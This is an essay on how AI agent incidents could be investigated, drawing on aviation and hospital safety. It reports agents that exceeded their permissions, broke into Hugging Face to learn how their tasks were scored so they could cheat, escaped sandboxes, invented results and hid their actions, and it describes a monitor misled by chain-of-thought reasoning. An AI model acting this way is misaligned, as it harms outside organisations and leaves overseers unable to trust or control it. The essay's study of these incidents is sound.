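The main weakness of England's national patient safety investigator is the size of its task. Health service staff record more than two million patient safety incidents a year, and the investigator can publish at most a few dozen investigations. It looks for national patterns and leaves individual cases largely to hospitals, which then investigate themselves. Harm in hospitals is also harder to recognise than a crash, because sick patients sometimes die even after perfect care. An AI agent's wrongful refusals resemble hospital harm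 more than a plane crash, because they are numerous, scattered and easy to mistake for bad luck.

The body may also lose its independence. In July 2025 the government accepted a recommendation to move it into the Care Quality Commission, the regulator that inspects hospitals. This could save money and make it easier to follow up recommendations. It would also put investigators inside an organisation whose inspections may have missed the problem they are investigating, a conflict of interest that Congress removed from American aviation in 1974.

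### Objections

Investigations of this kind are expensive, and even the NTSB can't do all of them properly. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports that in recent years the NTSB has left the work at the scene to the FAA or others in about one in five fatal crashes. When choosing cases, NTSB staff may also consider whether a crash will attract media coverage or involved a celebrity. An agency for AI incidents would have to be far more selective, because there are many more of them than plane crashes.

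Accident investigations are also slow. The NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash and 25 to investigate the Ford crashes, and AIN's *A glimpse at how NTSB conducts investigations* (2007) mentions one investigation that lasted four and a half years. By then an AI developer would have replaced the model several times. Investigators can reduce the delay by publishing early warnings. Six weeks after the 2025 collision near Reagan airport, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations to restrict helicopters there, long before it had determined the cause.

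Investigators' dependence on the companies they investigate is harder to fix. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal Autopilot crash because the company had published its own account of the evidence. The NTSB kept its authority but lost the routine help of the people who best understood the car's data. The threat of removal works well on aircraft manufacturers, because they expect to deal with the NTSB for decades, but less well on a company that would rather argue its case in public.

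The most serious objection comes from victims, who may want someone to answer for what happened. In 2011, six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis in a Leicester hospital after a junior doctor, Hadiza Bawa-Garba, failed to recognise how ill he was. She had recently returned from maternity leave and was covering for absent colleagues, and a computer failure had delayed his test results. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. When the High Court had her struck off the medical register in 2018, thousands of doctors protested that she was taking the blame for a failing hospital, and some said they would stop writing frankly about their mistakes. Jack's mother, Nicola, had campaigned for her to be struck off and was appalled when the Court of Appeal reversed the decision.

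Both sides were partly right. Punishing the doctor did nothing about the staffing or the computers, and probably made other doctors less candid. But a family that receives only a list of contributing factors may reasonably feel that nobody has taken responsibility. Aviation leaves blame and compensation to the courts. That works only if victims can get their case heard, and people harmed by an AI agent may struggle to prove theirs without the evidence that investigators have promised to protect.

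## Who investigates AI incidents, and with what access

The NTSB investigated the Uber crash in Tempe because the AI system was driving a car on a public road. If an AI agent in an office dismisses the wrong people or pays a fraudster, no public agency is responsible for finding out why. The company usually investigates itself, sometimes with outsiders it has invited. Everyone else relies on news reports or on officials whose powers exist for other purposes.

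### Companies' own reviews

A developer that runs its own agent has access to almost everything about an incident, including the logs, the staff, the model and its training data, while a deployer that bought the agent usually has only its own logs, instructions and staff.

Investigators with full access may still fail to identify the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues point out that after GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause it. Anthropic had to correct its July 2026 diagnosis of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, a post on the blog of the Italian technology company noze. An automated monitor flagged 1% of actions when it could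 read the model's chain of thought, but about 50% when it couldn't, apparently because the written reasoning made the actions look acceptable. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, so it seems sensible to look at what an agent did before reading its reasons.

### News databases and public officials

Several public databases collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more reports, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for incidents. Its entry on the summer's break-ins, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), is a short AI-generated summary that covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents together and gives no technical cause.

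Such databases show that an incident happened and what kinds of incident make the news. They usually don't show why an incident happened, because companies don't volunteer prompts or chains of thought. They also miss incidents nobody writes about, which probably include most wrongful refusals of small claims.

In December 2025 the Future Society, a non-profit, called for a national US database to which companies would report incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). An earlier proposal, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, would combine compulsory reports from organisations with voluntary ones, including some from journalists and the public. The combined system would suit AI agents used by businesses better, since people whose claims an insurer's agent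 refused may notice a fault before the insurer does.

Officials can sometimes compel evidence that no database contains, but they usually do so to determine whether someone broke the law. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI faced demands from state attorneys general and from Senator Josh Hawley, who sent it 16 questions for a subcommittee inquiry, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Few such offices have staff who could make sense of a thousand agent transcripts. METR's *Updates* lists written testimony to the Senate from METR's president, Chris Painter, under 30 September, so the Senate was partly relying on the same small group of outsiders that OpenAI had invited in.

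### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the most detailed outside investigation of an AI agent incident so far. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they spent six days there before publishing on 26 August.

The extra visits let METR's investigators see more transcripts and correct a misreading. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Until then, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, referred to a stage of some project. They learned that it was part of the name of an agent that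 was assigning work to many of the others.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they tested whether the material they had was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' improvised message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board, although many transcripts had small gaps. Direct access would have been better, but this check was a good substitute.

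About 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that they broke in mainly to learn how the scoring of their tasks worked. Early reports had said they were trying to steal the answers to a hacking test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers anyway, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

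Impossible tasks caused much of the behaviour, so preventing it is a reason to remove those tasks from the test as well as secure the answers. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on securing them.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model that METR couldn't use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers had no access either. That was sensible containment, but it prevented the most informative experiment, which was to put the same model in the same situation and change one thing.

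The amount of text was another problem. If each transcript were a million words long, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 43 years to read 1,300 of them. The investigators therefore used AI agents, with roughly $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an attacker had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

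These AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers, so the investigators were using a model to examine the conduct of its copies. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught one. The counts they made with its help, including the number of agents in the attack, deserve some caution.

### Whether the terms were too narrow

OpenAI set the period under investigation and agreed to seven questions, including one it had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the incident. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI had responded. In HFACS terms, METR could examine the unsafe acts and some of their preconditions, but not supervision or the organisation. No outsider therefore examined the staff's decision in June to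 let the test continue, although stopping it then may have been the best chance to prevent the intrusion.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR was free to describe the terms. It stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

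Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI objected that, as far as they knew, outsiders had examined the incident only "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Some readers of the report admired the investigators' work but were harsher on OpenAI, which they thought was getting credit for an independent investigation without submitting to one.

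METR wrote in its report that bringing in outsiders early and voluntarily set "an excellent precedent". It also admitted that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, though it stood by its conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have this concern because it doesn't need an invitation to investigate.

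Later events partly support the reply. In October, METR reported that one of its staff and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of agents, one of the subjects that the August terms had excluded, and had found several new weaknesses. But another company could offer only two days, 285 transcripts of its own choosing and no return visit, and still claim to be following OpenAI's example.

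METR's work at Anthropic shows how greater access can come with less freedom to publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) relied on much better access, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take more of them on trust.

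Neither was an incident investigation. METR's list of updates for the autumn contains no report on the four break-ins by Claude models, but the list also omits the Hugging Face report, so a report on the break-ins could exist without being listed.

### METR's catalogue and what it asks for

METR was already collecting incidents before the Hugging Face intrusion. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents had escaped from restricted test systems, given themselves extra permissions, invented results or hidden what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed non-public information. METR (2026) rates incidents on two scales, one for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task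 and one for how much it did to hide this.

The two scales help separate problems that need different fixes. An agent that openly exceeds its spending limit needs a technical limit, while one that stays within the limit but invents receipts needs records that it can't edit. The catalogue doesn't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed properly or how many incidents went unnoticed.

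METR wants companies to track such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. It published its proposal on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The table compares the access METR asked for with the access it got.

| Access METR wants | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind most of the attack |
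| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Retraining a model without some of the data, for the most thorough investigations | Out of scope |

The last two rows concern root causes. If agents cheated in thousands of training exercises and scored well, the developer may have taught them to cheat, and a new rule in their instructions won't remove the habit. Only someone with access to the training data can check whether this happened. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower investigation.

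### The causes of one fraudulent payment

Most business incidents don't need an investigation on that scale, but they do need a method. Ezell and colleagues use three kinds of cause to choose which records to keep, and these can also guide an investigation. System factors are the same wherever the agent works, contextual factors belong to the particular situation, and cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes. Cognitive errors are the last step before the harm, but system and contextual factors usually lead to them.

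Suppose fraudsters send a company a £2 million invoice in the name of its regular builder, with new bank details. The company's AI agent has instructions to confirm any change of details with the supplier. The agent writes to the email address on the invoice, the fraudsters confirm the change, and the agent pays them.

| Kind of cause | In this case | Where the evidence is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
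| System | The instructions didn't specify where to find the supplier's address, and the vendor's software removed the warning that marks emails from outside | Instructions, software code | The company, the vendor |
| Context | The invoice was forged, and the agent could make large payments but couldn't open the supplier directory | The email, the agent's permissions | The company |
| Cognitive error | The agent treated the fraudsters' reply as independent confirmation | Tool calls, chain of thought | The developer, through training |

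An investigator who stopped at the cognitive error would report that the agent was fooled, and the company might buy a different model. The other two rows contain cheaper and more reliable remedies. But the framework has no separate category for management. Someone allowed the agent to pay £2 million without a second signature, and an investigator would need a method such as CAST to find out why that had seemed reasonable.

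The company can estimate how much each factor mattered by replaying the case in a copy of the system that can't move money. Suppose the agent pays in 70 of 100 runs with the original setup, in 40 when the warning is restored, and in 5 when it has to use an address from the directory. The changes prevent 30 and 65 payments respectively. These add up to 95, more than the original 70, because either change alone would have stopped some of the same payments. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute a fixed share of the loss to the missing warning.

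### What incident records leave out

Investigators learn more when they can compare one incident with hundreds of others. Sidhu and colleagues find that current records don't allow this.

The databases define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD requires actual harm and has a separate category for hazards. If the company's bank had blocked the £2 million payment, the event would be an incident in the first and a hazard in the second. Someone comparing their totals could mistake this difference in counting for a difference in safety.

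Some databases also sort incidents by cause and others by harm. This is less of a problem, according to the paper, because the two are used to answer different questions. But the AI Incident Database hasn't applied any of its classification schemes to all its records, so even a simple comparison over time is difficult.

The largest gap is in reporting near misses. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for collecting them, although other dangerous industries routinely use them to detect problems. A company whose bank blocked its AI agent's payment has no equivalent of NASA's reporting scheme for pilots. It would have to tell competitors or a regulator that the agent had nearly lost £2 million, and would get nothing in return.

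Official forms may not help much with analysis either. The European Commission's template has open questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, with the definitive cause left to a later report. The OECD's framework offers specific categories, such as overreliance and human error. Open questions allow a company to describe something new, but also to give a short, vague answer. The Commission's template also has a gap in hiring and dismissal cases, because its questions about who was harmed focus on users, and the user in those cases is the employer rather than the harmed applicant or worker.

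### Proposals for a public investigator

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Common Dreams reports that the body could compel documents and testimony, employ people who can examine the systems, and work with outside experts such as METR. The proposal also gives developers some protection. Investigations would begin only after clear triggers and cover only the incident, the law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies don't face several inquiries into the same facts.

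A death or a break-in at another organisation is easy to recognise, but if those were the only triggers for an investigation, the investigating body would examine AI developers' accidents and almost never an ordinary business decision. A third trigger could be a single fault that harms, say, more than 1,000 people, but the body would usually have to rely on companies to find and count the people harmed.

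The body would also need money for computing. METR's six-day investigation used about $400,000 of computing. Twenty investigations a year on that scale would cost $8 million, more than half the annual budget of the US Chemical Safety Board. Accepting free credits would make a public agency dependent on the companies it investigates. Congress could instead require companies to provide the computing, much as parties to an NTSB investigation provide engineers. More private money is currently available. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, roughly five times the chemical board's annual budget, though this must also pay for its other research.

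Protecting evidence from lawsuits would be harder than in aviation. The law could separate facts from conclusions, as it does for the US National Transportation Safety Board. The investigators' analysis and their interviews with staff could stay out of court, while logs, instructions and permissions remained available to claimants. If the law protected everything the investigators collected, a company could hand over its most damaging log to them and then refuse to give it to a dismissed worker's lawyer.

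The bills now before Congress don't go this far, and some deal only with reporting. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) on 25 June, before the Hugging Face intrusion. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Developers would have seven days from discovery to report, and the department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats, PYMNTS reports. A Senate bill, the *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), is meant to improve how the government tracks AI security and safety incidents. It was introduced on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion.

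A bill proposed in November comes closer to creating an investigator. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reports that it follows a series of technology outages. An earlier US body, the Cyber Safety Review Board, examined major cyber incidents from 2022 and published a highly critical report on Microsoft's security in 2024. Its members came from government and industry, and it had no power to compel evidence. The Trump administration dismissed them in January 2025 while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A new board would need subpoena power and members whom an administration can't easily remove.

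Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. States could act sooner. Fox-Sowell's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework from the Aspen Institute, an American think tank, that would give states clear steps to follow when AI produces unwanted or dangerous results.

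### How far the aviation comparison holds

AI incidents resemble harm in hospitals more than plane crashes, since many go unnoticed and there are far too many for one agency to investigate. A public body could investigate a few severe incidents in depth and, like England's patient safety investigator, look for patterns in the rest. It would also need to pick some cases at random, or it would learn mostly about the kinds of failure that attract press coverage.

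Evidence of an AI incident is more fragile than the wreckage of a crash because it sits on computers that belong to the company under investigation, where routine deletion or the agents themselves can damage it. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools for observing agents as security-critical. An investigator would need the power to order a company to keep its logs and the exact model version within hours of learning about an incident.

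Trade secrets are an obstacle to investigations in both aviation and AI, but aircraft manufacturers have shared designs with investigators under agreed rules for decades. AI developers are competing over the training methods that an investigator would most want to examine.

In other respects, AI incidents are easier to investigate. An investigator can rerun an agent's decision if the model still exists and someone is allowed to run it, whereas the NTSB can't repeat a crashed flight with a different pilot. Investigations can also be quick. METR published about six weeks after the break-in, much sooner than the NTSB did after the Tempe crash, although METR had far fewer questions to answer.

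### What a deployer can find out alone

The company that lost £2 million has no right to examine the model's training, and its vendor may have none either. But the company can still use the invoice, the emails, the agent's instructions and permissions, and any records it kept of the tool calls to establish what the agent did and which safeguards were missing.

The company can also replay the case with another developer's model, keeping everything else the same. If both models pay the fraudsters in most runs, the instructions or the tools are probably at fault. If only the original model does, the model is a more likely cause. The test isn't conclusive, because developers train on similar material and their models can share a weakness. But it costs little and gives the company evidence to show the vendor.

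The vendor can answer questions that the company can't, such as whether the model or the software changed before the payment, and whether other customers have reported the same fraud. The vendor may not want to answer, so it is best to agree on a right to those answers when signing the contract.

The company needs the developer's help to find out why training produced a model that trusts a reply from the address it is supposed to be checking. It can still have someone phone the supplier before the next change of bank details without knowing the reason. The developer's other customers are harder to protect, because the same fraudsters may have tried the same trick on thirty of them, and each may believe it was the only target.
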